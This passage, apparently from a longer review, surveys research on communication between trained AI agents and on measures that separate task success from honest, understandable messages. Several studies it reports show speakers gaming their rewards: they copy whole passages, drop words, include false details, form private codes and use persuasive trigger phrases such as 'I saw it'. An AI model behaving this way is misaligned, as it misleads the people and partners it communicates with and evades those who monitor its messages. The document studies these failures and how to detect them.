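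A larger, more capable listener might remove this problem, but it can still accept text that a person would find poor. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), the speaker was a pretrained language model called T5, which summarised a passage. The listener, a frozen version of T5 already trained to answer questions, then had to answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The speaker's reward was the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

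With no limit on message length, the speaker's reward rose, and its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 percent of it. In an early trial, one speaker copied everything. Copying is a good strategy because the speaker isn't shown which question the listener will receive.

The researchers then added a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × answer overlap − λ × (summary length ÷ passage length)

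λ sets how much brevity matters. When it is 0.5, a summary half as long as the passage that gives an answer overlap of 0.6 scores 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. A summary a tenth as long with an overlap of only 0.2 scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 as well. The speaker can lose two thirds of its usefulness to the listener without losing any of its score.

At this setting and above, the summaries became shorter and the listener's answers became worse than before training. The speaker dropped function words such as "the" and "of". One summary of a long paragraph about the Apollo landing sites consisted of "(31 mi) above the Moon."

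Stöpler and colleagues had already found a likely reason for the missing function words. When they removed all such words from the original passages, the listener's answers became only slightly worse. Leaving these words out also made messages shorter.

A second penalty used *surprisal*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Leaving out "the" reduces surprisal only slightly because the word is easy to predict, and the ungrammatical result may make the next word more surprising. Under this penalty the wording changed much less, and the listener's answers did not deteriorate until λ reached 0.9. The choice of penalty therefore affected the speaker's style even with the same frozen listener.

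Some of the published summaries also contain false statements. The source passage says that the Apollo 11 flag had fallen over, but a summary written under the surprisal penalty says that the mission's flags were still standing. Another, written with no penalty, moves an event from 2009 to 2008 and repeats it three times. These examples come from a single passage, and the untrained model may have made similar mistakes. But they show that a summary can earn a fairly high reward despite errors, because the listener answers only the question it receives.

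Training didn't improve the speaker's grammar under any of the penalties. When the researchers tried the game with a speaker they had trained from scratch on much less text, the reward never rose and the output became nonsense. They used a small model and only 240 training steps in the main experiment, so a longer run might do better.

### A frozen listener and human judges

With stronger models, training against a frozen listener can make messages much easier for people to understand. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter language model that can interpret images, to describe an object in a photograph. A frozen copy of Molmo, acting as the listener, had to point to the object. People later heard the descriptions and clicked on what they thought the speaker meant.

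Training on success alone made the speaker's descriptions more informative but also longer. People found the right object 75.2 percent of the time with the untrained speaker and 86.0 percent with the trained one, while the average description grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words. Descriptions by people averaged only 3.4 words and led to 92.5 percent success.

Other rewards based on the same frozen listener had different effects. One gave credit if the listener pointed to the target at any point in the description. Descriptions then averaged 24.4 words, and people succeeded 85.0 percent of the time. Another gave credit only up to the point where the listener first found the target, plus a reward for ending a successful message. The speaker then wrote two words on average, and people succeeded 66.8 percent of the time. Two words were evidently enough for the frozen listener to find the target more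 often than a person could.

A third reward credited each word for moving the listener's guess closer to the target. The resulting speaker did well when the researchers tested it with Qwen2.5-VL, a model not used in its training. With people it scored 73.9 percent, below the untrained speaker, although it used only 4.4 words. Wright and Suhr conclude that some of its behaviour was harder for people to understand. The difference in score is small, but the mismatch between the results with Qwen2.5-VL and with people suggests that a second language model can miss the same problems as the first.

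### What freezing the listener removes and leaves

Freezing the listener prevents changes of meaning that both agents would have to adopt. "Punk" can't become an ordinary word for a child if the listener keeps translating it as "punk". Codes like the crewmates' silence in Among Us can't develop either, because the listener would have to learn a new rule.

The speaker can still exploit mistakes the listener already makes, such as confidently interpreting nonsense. It can also drop anything the listener doesn't need, such as function words, and include false details that don't affect the listener's answer.

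The results therefore suggest that both learning and frozen listeners can distort a speaker's language. In the picture game, speakers depart further from ordinary meaning when the listener is also learning, but a frozen listener protects the language only where it responds like the people who are meant to understand it. Molmo's responses were close enough to people's that training the speaker on plain success helped human listeners. The shape-game listener was so unreliable outside its training vocabulary that the speaker could succeed without using English.

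## The difference between task success and communicative quality

By its score, the speaker in the coloured-shapes game communicated very well, but a person could hardly have learned anything from its messages.

For a given speaker, listener and game, task success is the average payoff

S = Σₓ p(x) Σₘ π(m | x) Σₐ ρ(a | m) r(x, a)

where p(x) is how often situation x comes up, π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker then sends message m, ρ(a | m) is the probability that the listener responds with action a, and r(x, a) is the payoff. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, S is the win rate. S depends on the listener as much as on the speaker, so the same message can win with one partner and lose with another.

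### Five properties of a good message

Communicative quality means that a message is informative about what the speaker knows, it is true, the listener understands it as intended, outsiders can understand it too, and it wastes no effort. These five properties overlap with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being truthful and saying enough but not too much. A pair of agents can score highly even when their messages lack any one of the five.

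*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example of messages that are true but uninformative. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely and the delivery doesn't depend on the order, each agent can truthfully report a 50 percent chance of a match, whatever it has seen. If the warehouse instead nearly always sends the right connector, a listener that ignores the reports and approves every order still scores highly, like the listener that always prepared for a land attack.

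False messages also don't always lower the score. If only one basket has handles, a listener will find "the red basket with handles" even if the basket is brown. Zeng and colleagues noticed that an AI listener in their basket game sometimes placed the right basket after an incorrect description.

Similarly, people can succeed despite a misunderstanding. Someone writes "meet me at the bank", meaning the riverside, and their friend goes to the bank where they keep their money. If that bank is by the river, the two still meet.

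Partners can succeed by using a private code that outsiders don't understand. For example, two card players who agree that a remark about the weather means "play a heart" can win all evening while the rest of the table hears small talk. In the picture game, trained listeners also did better than people when paired with several of the speakers.

Wasted effort doesn't lower the score unless the game penalizes it. In the basket game, AI listeners often repeated a whole description back to the speaker, where people wrote "got it". How much effort a pair appears to waste also depends on whether it is measured in turns or in length of text. In the tangram game of Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 pairs needed only 2.0 turns per correct guess, compared with 2.6 for human pairs, but the GPT-5 turns were far longer.

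An agent can also fail at a task despite receiving a good message. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a table of 1,024 yes-or-no decisions and sent all of it in a compact code. The reader, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, had to look up a specified entry and gave the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason about the same messages, it got all 25 right.

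Larger comparisons also find that task success and communicative quality are loosely related. *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021) compared models on three dialogue games and found that models with similar success wrote dialogues that scored very differently on its linguistic measures. In *CRAFT* (2026), several agents guide a builder, and language models grade the agents' messages. A grade for whether the messages together told the builder enough distinguished successful turns from unsuccessful ones, but the grades for individual messages did not.

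### The functional view

Some researchers would say that these properties matter only as far as they help the agents reach their goals. In *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) propose what they call a utilitarian definition of understanding, under which an agent understands language only when it can use language productively to reach its goals. Communicative success then reduces to task success. They were reacting to language tests built on fixed collections of text, which in their view treat language as an end in itself.

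There are good reasons to hold this view. Revere's lantern code was arbitrary and had no meaning apart from the coordination it made possible, but nobody would call it defective for that. A couple who have called the remote control "the doofer" for twenty years communicate perfectly well. If the agents are meant to coordinate and they do, it is hard to see what else they should have achieved.

The connector example shows that the definition must change in at least one way. A listener that approves every order succeeds without using the messages, so its success isn't evidence of communication. A defender of the functional view can fix this by counting only the success that the messages add.

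The view also has to specify which partners and tasks count. In the environment Gauthier and Mordatch proposed, some agents already speak a fixed language such as English, and a learner has to acquire it to get their help. Their eventual aim was agents that could work with people. So even by their standard, a high score between two trained agents does not show how well they would do with new partners, new tasks or human readers.

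### New partners

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Successful Misunderstandings* that two agents can coordinate perfectly while giving every signal opposite meanings. In their game, the sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action, and both agents get +1 if the receiver chooses it and −1 otherwise.

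Nobody tells the agents which action goes with which colour. The sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the light, so they share only the signal and the reward. They invent the signals as they go. Each agent sends in some rounds and receives in others. It keeps one set of running totals for the reward each signal has earned with each colour when it was sending, and another for the reward each signal has earned with each action when it was receiving.

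To check whether the agents understood each other, the researchers looked up what the sender would have done if it had received its own signal. If the receiver did the same thing, it had acted as the sender intended.

They ran the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 episodes (single rounds of the game), the pairs earned the maximum reward and used about two signals, but the receiver met the sender's intent in only 49 percent of episodes. This average combines two very different outcomes. In about 40 percent of runs the receiver met the sender's intent nearly every time, and in another 40 percent or so it practically never did. (The reported spread between runs, a standard deviation of 0.49, suggests that the true shares were closer to half each.)

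The table shows how agents A and B can win every round with opposite meanings. The correct action is to open the switch for red and close it for green. "Ba" and "du" stand for the two signals.

| Sender | Light | Signal | What the receiver does | What the sender would have done | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | ba | Opens | Close | +1 |
| A | Green | du | Closes | Open | +1 |
| B | Red | du | Opens | Close | +1 |
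| B | Green | ba | Closes | Open | +1 |

Agent A sends "ba" for red but closes the switch when it receives "ba". Agent B sends "ba" for green but opens the switch when it receives "ba". The game requires each agent's way of sending to fit the other's way of receiving. No agent plays with itself, so nothing makes an agent use "ba" the same way when sending and receiving.

The mismatch can also mislead the agents about their world. If A assumes that B reads "ba" as A does, A will wrongly conclude that closing the switch earns the reward when the light is red.

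A and B have two one-way codes, and each works every time, so a defender of the functional view could still say that nothing has gone wrong. But some pairs fail to communicate when a third agent, C, joins. C hears "ba" from A when the light is red and from B when it is green, so no single response is right for both. When C sends, no single signal for red works with both A and B. Unless A or B changes, at most four of the six sender-receiver pairs can work, which gives an average reward of at most 0.33.

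Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent to all their pairs, including those that had reached shared meanings. The average reward was 0.62 after 100 episodes and 0.80 after 10,000. On a scale from −1 to +1, 0.80 means that 90 percent of rounds succeeded. The groups that began with shared meanings learned to coordinate again, so most of the failures came from groups that began with opposite meanings.

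The experiment's design probably made recovery harder. By the time the third agent arrived, the original two no longer tried random signals or actions, and new failures had to outweigh totals built up over thousands of successful rounds.

Populations of three agents that all interacted from the start did much better. They reached an average reward of 0.99, met the sender's intent in 98 percent of episodes, and recovered soon after a fourth agent joined. They did better because agents B and C both have to respond correctly to agent A's signals, so they must respond to them in the same way. A and C must also agree on how to respond to B's signals. If all three use the same two signals, they all respond to them in the same way, and A would respond correctly to its own messages.

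Adding a third agent doesn't ensure good communication if two of the three never interact. In that setup, the population still earned a reward of 0.99, but receivers met the sender's intent only half the time. When all three could interact, the average reward settled at 0.71. Four agents in two groups, with no contact within a group, ended at 0.68.

Kondylidis and colleagues say that ensuring shared meanings requires three agents and unrestricted contact. Pairs can also develop shared meanings, as roughly half did, but only by luck. For larger populations, they suggest using a team of three to detect whether other agents share its meanings, since an agent that succeeds with a member of the team probably does.

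These agents are simple tables of numbers, not language models, and because they are in separate rooms, they see far less than language agents do in most games. A language model also starts with English and usually has the rules. With only the rule that red calls for an open switch, A could work out that B uses "ba" for green. The experiment shows that agents can score perfectly while giving the same words opposite meanings, but it doesn't show how often this happens between trained language agents.

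### New tasks

A pair of agents may also have a code that works only for the cases it has practised. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found this in agents that invented their own language. Their game had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object. The other had to find out two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. Both agents earned 1 if the final guess had both attributes right and lost 10 otherwise. The agents trained with REINFORCE on 80 percent of the objects.

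The researchers tried three settings, and in each one the agents got every training object right. Their success on new objects varied widely:

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answering agent's memory | Both attributes right, training objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

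When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object its own pair of symbols, so the agents had no agreed pair for a new object. With vocabularies of 3 and 12 symbols, they had exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value, but they didn't use them that way. The meaning of an answer depended on the question and on the other answer, which made the code very hard to interpret.

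In the last setting, the answering agent forgot the first exchange before the second began, so it couldn't give a symbol different meanings in different rounds. When the question was about colour, "1" now always meant blue. An outsider with a list of these meanings could predict what the agents would say about an object they had never seen.

The test set contained only about 13 objects, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large. The training scores alone gave no reason to prefer any of the three languages.

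### Human readers

In the word game Taboo, a player describes a word for someone else to guess without using any of the forbidden words on a list. This lets researchers compare obeying the rules with getting a meaning across. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. The study did not train the models on the game, so its results can't show how a reward affects language. They do show that a message can satisfy a measurable rule and still fail to convey its meaning. For example, Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear or light rain.

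To keep Gemma from using the forbidden words, the researchers listed them in the prompt, filtered them out as the model wrote, or steered the model's internal activity away from the concepts behind them. They estimated how well a description evoked its target word by giving the description to Gemma as the guesser and checking whether the beginning of the word was among the ten most likely next tokens.

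| Method | Descriptions that obeyed the rules | Target among the guesser's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of forbidden words | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Filter set before writing | 98.5% | 17.5% |
| Filter applied during writing | 96.4% | 17.0% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 21.1% |

Every method made Gemma follow the rules more often but made its descriptions harder to guess. Both filters did better than the prompt on both measures, so the trade-off wasn't strict. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote the descriptions with its reasoning turned off, the filters made them easier for Gemma to guess than unrestricted ones. That gain may be partly because 17.5 percent of the filtered descriptions contained the target word.

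People who read the models' descriptions guessed the word 38 percent of the time when the researchers had used a filter and 23 percent when they had used a prompt. The samples were small (the percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64), so the difference could be due to chance.

The gap between people and models was much larger when people wrote the clues. Other people guessed the word from 95 percent of spontaneous clues and 85 percent of carefully written ones. Gemma had the target among its top ten for only 10 percent of the spontaneous clues and 25 percent of the careful ones, and gpt-oss-20b for almost none. Testing messages only on model listeners can therefore undervalue those that people understand and overvalue those that they don't.

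Language models can communicate poorly with a new partner even when both know English. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 in the basket game, and accuracy in the first round was 25 or 33 percent, depending on which model described the baskets. Two copies of GPT-5.2 started at 92 percent. The researchers ran each mixed pairing at most twice. Nobody had trained either model on the game, so a private code is an unlikely explanation. The models may instead have differed in how well they saw the pictures or followed the instructions.

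Jones and colleagues found that speakers in their tangram game generally kept more of a description's wording after it had worked than after it had failed. AI speakers with human listeners were the exception, with no significant difference between the two cases. They may have been missing the feedback that shows a speaker which words a particular person understands.

A defender of the functional view can accept all of these results and say that the games measured success too narrowly, because success with unfamiliar partners, with people and on new objects also counts. This broader measure can cover truth, since calling a brown basket red causes a failure once somebody uses the description to order one. It can also cover wasted effort if the score includes a penalty for each word.

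With a standard this broad, the functional view and the five properties would agree about most messages. But nobody can test a message with every partner and for every use. We can check whether a description is true by looking at the basket once, while finding a task where it matters that the description is false could take a long time.

Defining successful communication by whether it achieves a goal is harder to defend in games where the players want different things. When the imposter in Among Us gets an innocent crewmate ejected, the accusation achieves the speaker's goal by defeating the listeners'. Whether it counts as successful communication then depends on whose goal one chooses, and the definition gives no reason to choose the speaker's.

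## Measures that tell task success from communicative quality

A win rate can't show whether a speaker that writes "I saw it" actually saw anything. To find out, researchers can compare its messages with what it observed and what the listener did, count or alter the words, or give the messages to another listener. Each method holds part of the game fixed, so it can miss faults in that part.

### Signalling and listening

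*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. A speaker shows *positive signalling* when its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A listener shows *positive listening* when at least one message makes it behave differently than an empty message would. Most agents that can communicate meet both conditions to some degree, so the important difference is how strongly they meet them.

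Mutual information gives the strength of signalling:

I(X; M) = Σ p(x, m) log₂ [ p(x, m) / ( p(x) p(m) ) ]

Here x is what the speaker observes and m is its message. The result is 0 when the two are unrelated. This measure gave 1 bit for the honest speaker in the accusation game and 0 for the one that always says "I saw".

*Speaker consistency* uses the same formula with the speaker's own next action in place of x. It suits games where the speaker also acts, for example by casting a vote it has announced, but it misses messages about what the speaker saw earlier.

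For listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter keeps the situation fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn and records the probability of each action. The influence in that situation is

C = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ ρ(a | m) log₂ [ ρ(a | m) / p(a) ]

where ρ(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after message m, and p(a) is the average of that probability over the messages. The experimenter then averages C over many rounds.

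The causal influence score depends on the weight p(m) that each message gets. In the accusation game, the listener ejects the suspect with probability 0.9 after "I saw" and 0.4 after "I suspect". The table gives the score for this listener, in bits, under three weightings.

| Weight given to each phrase | Speaker matches phrase to evidence | Speaker always says "I saw" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.21 | 0.21 |
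| The speaker's use of it over all rounds | 0.21 | 0 |
| The speaker's probability of using it in that round | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the listener ejects the suspect 65 percent of the time, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about its action. Knowing the phrase reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the influence is 0.21 bits. Both speakers get the same result because the equally weighted measure depends only on the listener.

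The published algorithm uses the weighting in the last row. Given strong evidence, the honest speaker would never say "I suspect", so only one phrase has any weight and the score is 0. Any speaker whose observation fully determines its message gets the same score, honest or not.

Equal weights are therefore better for finding trigger words, because they include phrases that the speaker has stopped using. Suppose the listener always ejected the suspect after "I saw" and never after "I suspect". The listener's causal influence score would be 1 bit, the maximum for two equally weighted phrases, even if the speaker said "I saw" in every round and so scored 0 for signalling.

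A stricter definition of listening doesn't exclude trigger words either. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) count how many other messages would have led to a different action. If a listener ejects the suspect after one of five phrases and does nothing after the other four, the trigger phrase gets a count of four, the highest possible, and each of the others gets one. The gap between these counts is a better warning sign than the trigger phrase's count alone.

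Agents can also send signals that their partners ignore. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games where both players see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time. The payoffs change at random every round and differ between the players, so each player could benefit from knowing what the other will do.

Speaker consistency can be well above zero even when an agent's messages can't affect anyone. In games with two, four and eight actions per player, it reached 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54, compared with nearly 0 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But it was about the same, at 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60, when the researchers repeated the training and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived.

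The signalling was a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message, so the two became correlated. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to between 0.02 and 0.12.

Causal influence detected the problem. In 89 to almost 100 percent of games, depending on the number of actions, it was within 2 percent of its minimum. (The minimum in the published results is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, where the formula above gives 0, so the raw values are not comparable with those in the table.)

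Measures that rely on recorded messages and actions, without changing any of them, can also miss real listening. Suppose the speaker always announces its next action truthfully and the listener always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the listener's first action is the best reply about half the time, whichever action the speaker announces. *Instantaneous coordination*, a measure that pools all the rounds, then averages 0 even though the listener uses every message.

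Even a pair that scores well on both signalling and listening may use false or private language, such as "dog" for every car.

### Concentration, repetition and vocabulary growth

Measures of the words alone are easy to compute because they need only the text. One is the entropy of the messages, −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), which falls when a speaker uses a few messages most of the time. In the accusation game, the honest speaker's messages have an entropy of 1 bit, and those of the speaker that always says "I saw" have an entropy of 0.

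Entropy correctly indicates a problem in this case, but it can easily mislead. A speaker that chose its phrase by tossing a coin would also score 1 bit while revealing nothing about the evidence. If the evidence were strong in 95 percent of rounds, the honest speaker's entropy would fall to 0.29 bits even though it was just as honest.

Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, combine several measures of variety into one score between 0 and 1:

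CORE = E × (1 − R)^α × (1 − S)^β

E is high when the conversations spread evenly over many clusters of similar content. R is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once, and S is the average similarity in meaning between consecutive turns.

The exponents come from two statistical laws of language. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, so a high α means a few words dominate. Under Heaps' law, a text of n words contains about K n^β different words, where K is a constant, so a high β means the vocabulary keeps growing.

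For example, if the conversations fall evenly into four of eight possible clusters, E is 0.67. With R at 0.4, S at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 0.6, the score is then 0.67 × 0.36 × 0.66, or about 0.16.

Pandey and colleagues applied the measure to 5,760 conversations between eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models were prompted to solve a puzzle together, outwit an opponent in a negotiation or chat casually.

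| Setting | CORE | Zipf exponent α | Heaps exponent β | Average number of different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.163 | 2.03 | 0.604 | 1,059 |
| Competitive | 0.155 | 1.97 | 0.600 | 1,163 |
| Casual | 0.247 | 1.90 | 0.637 | 1,699 |

The cooperative conversations relied most on a few frequent words. The paper says that cooperation produced higher Heaps exponents, but its own averages show vocabulary growing fastest in casual conversation. The choice of model mattered more than the setting. When models talked to copies of themselves in the cooperative setting, scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.42.

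None of this shows how a game reward changes language, because the models received no reward and the researchers did not score whether the models solved a puzzle or won a negotiation. A test for a shortcut vocabulary would have to compare equal amounts of text from the same model before and after training, since longer samples contain more repeated sequences.

Awkwardly, the formula also gives a lower CORE score to a speaker whose vocabulary grows faster, if everything else stays the same. This is because 1 − S is normally below 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller.

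Bad messages can also get a high CORE score. Random tokens, like those the Among Us players produced under a weak KL penalty, would repeat few sequences and vary widely from turn to turn. A pair that sensibly reused "martini" for the same figure would lose points for repetition. CORE can help researchers find conversations worth reading, but it doesn't measure whether a repeated word has lost its meaning.

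### Deleting or replacing a suspected trigger word

A more direct test is to change the suspected phrase and leave the rest of the message and the game as they were. Its effect is

D = P(rewarded response | original message) − P(rewarded response | edited message)

In the hidden-role example, deleting "I saw it" cut agreement with the model's accusation from 80 to 35 percent, so D was 45 percentage points.

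A large effect doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because an eyewitness report ought to persuade people. Comparing several edits helps to explain it.

| Edit | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Delete "I saw it" | Whether the phrase matters at all |
| Replace it with "I watched it happen" | Whether listeners respond to the exact words or to the claim |
| Replace it with "I suspect it" | Whether they respond to the strength of the evidence claimed |
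| Add "I saw it" to a message without it | Whether the phrase also works in other messages |

These edits test the listener. To test the speaker, the experimenter has to replay the same round with and without the murder in the speaker's view and count how often it uses the phrase in each case. If the counts are about equal, the speaker uses the phrase whether or not it has seen the murder.

The experimenter also needs a control edit of the same size that leaves the claim unchanged. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so removing the messages may lower performance even if they contained nothing useful. An awkward deletion could have the same effect.

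For speakers trained on hidden-role games, this test remains a proposal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues measured only the effect of whole messages.

Denamganaï comes closer by swapping single words in a trained speaker's messages, though not in a game with votes. The speaker describes an activation vector, a list of numbers from inside a language model, in English. A listener trained with the speaker rebuilds the vector from the description.

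Replacing one word to make a claim false, such as "trademark" with "copyright", increased the error in the vector the listener rebuilt by an average of 0.06 degrees. Random single-word swaps increased it by 0.05 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting the description of a different vector increased it by 23.86 degrees. Lightly rewording a true description therefore increased the listener's error more than changing one word to make a claim false.

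Denamganaï also checked for a private code by having an outside model reword the descriptions. The typical rewording did 2 percent as much damage as substituting the description of another vector, while shuffling the original words did 15 percent as much. The listener seemed to depend more on word order than on the speaker's vocabulary. But about one rewording in twenty did more than 25 percent as much damage, and reading the rewordings did not reveal which ones. The outside model came from the same family as the speaker, so it may have shared some of the speaker's habits.

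### Success with strangers

All the tests so far can use the original listener, so they may miss a private code. In a new-partner test, the experimenter keeps the speaker and changes the listener. Cope and Schoots train several agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and then pair them with one another. For k agents, their score is

Z = [ 1 / ( k(k − 1) ) ] Σᵢ≠ⱼ S(i, j)

where S(i, j) is the success rate when agent i speaks and agent j listens. The corresponding score for familiar partners is the average of S(i, i).

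In one game, a teacher agent first shows a student agent how it labels three objects with five symbols. The teacher then sends one symbol, and the student has to name the object. Six agents trained in the usual way all scored 100 percent when paired with themselves. They averaged 39 percent over 30 pairings with agents they had not trained with, while random guessing would score 33 percent.

To find out why, Cope and Schoots put trained agents in the student's role and paired them with an artificial teacher that used a random code. The agents scored 0 for adapting to this code, although their own codes had a different symbol for each object. The students had learned their partners' codes during training and ignored the lesson at the start of each game. A clear code and perfect success therefore didn't mean that an agent could learn from a new partner.

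Testing an agent with a new partner is a good way to detect co-adaptation, but it can miss trigger words such as "I saw it", which influence new partners too. The choice of partner also matters, because success with another model doesn't guarantee success with people, as the photograph game with Molmo showed.

### Questions about the listener's beliefs

An experimenter can ask the listener what it believes before and after a message, without waiting for it to act. Sarkar and colleagues did this in Among Us, but they asked only about the vote, which is the response the game rewards. Asking "Did the speaker witness the murder?" would show whether the listener had also picked up a false belief about the evidence.

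Suppose a listener has learned that when honest speakers say "I saw", the suspect is guilty 90 percent of the time. It then meets a speaker that always says "I saw", and whose suspects are guilty 75 percent of the time. Ejecting the suspect may be the listener's best action in both cases, but with the new speaker it is 15 percentage points too confident that the suspect is guilty.

Researchers can also test whether the listener needed the message to predict its partner's action. Lowe and colleagues trained a network, called a *probe*, to predict one player's action from the information available to the other. Leaving out the messages did not significantly reduce the probe's accuracy, because it could predict the action about as well from the payoffs alone. The agents therefore had little to gain from listening, which helps to explain why they ignored messages that did depend on their partner's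 plans.

A probe like this shows what someone could learn from the available information, but not what the listener believes or whether it uses the information.

### Identification and discrimination

How much a message seems to convey also depends on the alternatives the listener has to rule out. Denamganaï compared two tests of the vector descriptions. In the *identification* test, the alternatives to each true description were descriptions of other vectors. In the *discrimination* test, they were near-copies of the true description that contained a false claim.

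Denamganaï used the speaker's own training partner as a stand-in for a human monitor. The partner rebuilt a vector from each competing description, and the description whose vector came closest to the real one won. This test was generous because a human monitor would not have the real vector.

The true description won all 320 comparisons in the identification test, which covered 40 conversations. It won 60.2 percent of comparisons against near-copies with one false claim, where guessing would give 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that second result ran from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, so it could be due to chance.

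The listener still matched a false copy to its own vector, out of 40 candidates, 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the original. A message can therefore contain plenty of information about its subject without helping the listener detect a particular false statement.

The discrimination test used only the 35 conversations for which a language model had confirmed at least one change in meaning, and all the results come from one trained pair. Denamganaï also assumed that each original description was true, because nobody can read a vector directly to check. The false claims concerned only the conversation's content, such as whether the user had asked about trademarks, not what the model intended.

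Adding close alternatives could likewise improve tests of language agents. A listener that can tell "Red killed Blue" from an account of another game may still be unable to tell it from "Red killed Purple". If a game never presents such alternatives, a high score doesn't show that the agents' messages can distinguish them.

### Common ground

Partners have *common ground* when they share information and know that they share it. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in a game where two players, each with three pictures, talk to work out which pictures they both have. Three vision-language models (VLMs), none trained on the game, each played 50 games with a copy of itself.

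The researchers used four groups of measures:

- *Grounding efficiency* combines the score with the number of words and turns.
- *Content alignment* is how closely a description matches its picture, as judged by CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.
- *Lexical adaptation* is how many new words a player adds when describing a picture again. Dropping words doesn't count, so shortening a description to "martini" wouldn't raise the rate.
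- *Human-likeness* is the statistical distance between the models' dialogues and people's.

People scored highest and used the fewest words, but took many more turns.

| Players | Average score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 was the most successful model, but GPT-4o-mini's dialogues were much closer to people's. A closer match between description and picture didn't predict a better score. People's descriptions matched the pictures least of all, and the match fell from round to round as they dropped details they no longer needed.

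Imai and colleagues also found that some of GPT-4.1's success came from copying. A player could reveal its guesses, such as "common, different, common", and its partner could give the same answers. This works only when both players happen to have the same correct labels, as they did in 56 of 150 rounds. Out of six possible points, GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 more in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 more.

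When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, the difference fell to 0.26 points. Splitting rounds by whether a suspected shortcut could work is a simple test that requires no access to the model, but someone has to think of the shortcut first.

These measures are less useful for detecting trigger words, because a speaker that writes "I saw it" every time adds few new words and may sound entirely human. The measures of wording also relied on automatic extraction. In a manual check, the extraction found only 55 percent of the descriptions, although almost everything it found was correct.

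### Certifying terms on shared events

Another approach is to test the vocabulary before agents use it to coordinate. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a procedure for deciding which terms two agents can safely share:

1. Show both agents the same events and ask whether a term applies to each. They can answer yes, no or neither.
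2. Count the events for which both answer yes or no, and how many of those pairs of answers contradict each other.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of contradiction.
4. Certify the term if this limit is low enough and both agents gave definite answers often enough.

With c contradictions in k comparisons, the observed rate is p = c/k and the limit is

u = [ p + z²/(2k) + z √( p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/k )

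If the agents never contradict each other in k comparisons, the upper bound on the contradiction rate simplifies to z²/(k + z²), where z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. The agents therefore need at least 52 comparisons to certify a term with a maximum contradiction rate of 5 percent, even if they agree every time.

Requiring this much evidence can exclude good words. In simulations with six colour words, agents that gave the words identical meanings but answered with slight noise certified only 3.8 of the six on average. When the agents' meanings were unrelated, they certified no words in 95 of 100 runs.

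Schoenegger and colleagues also trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to apply six content-moderation labels differently. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed certification. Disagreement was 5.3 percent with all six labels and 2.6 percent with the two certified ones. They tested only 50 new cases, so the lower figure probably reflects one or two contradictions.

This test could detect the successful misunderstandings that Kondylidis and colleagues found. Two agents that send "ba" for different colours will disagree when both see a red light and have to say whether "ba" applies.

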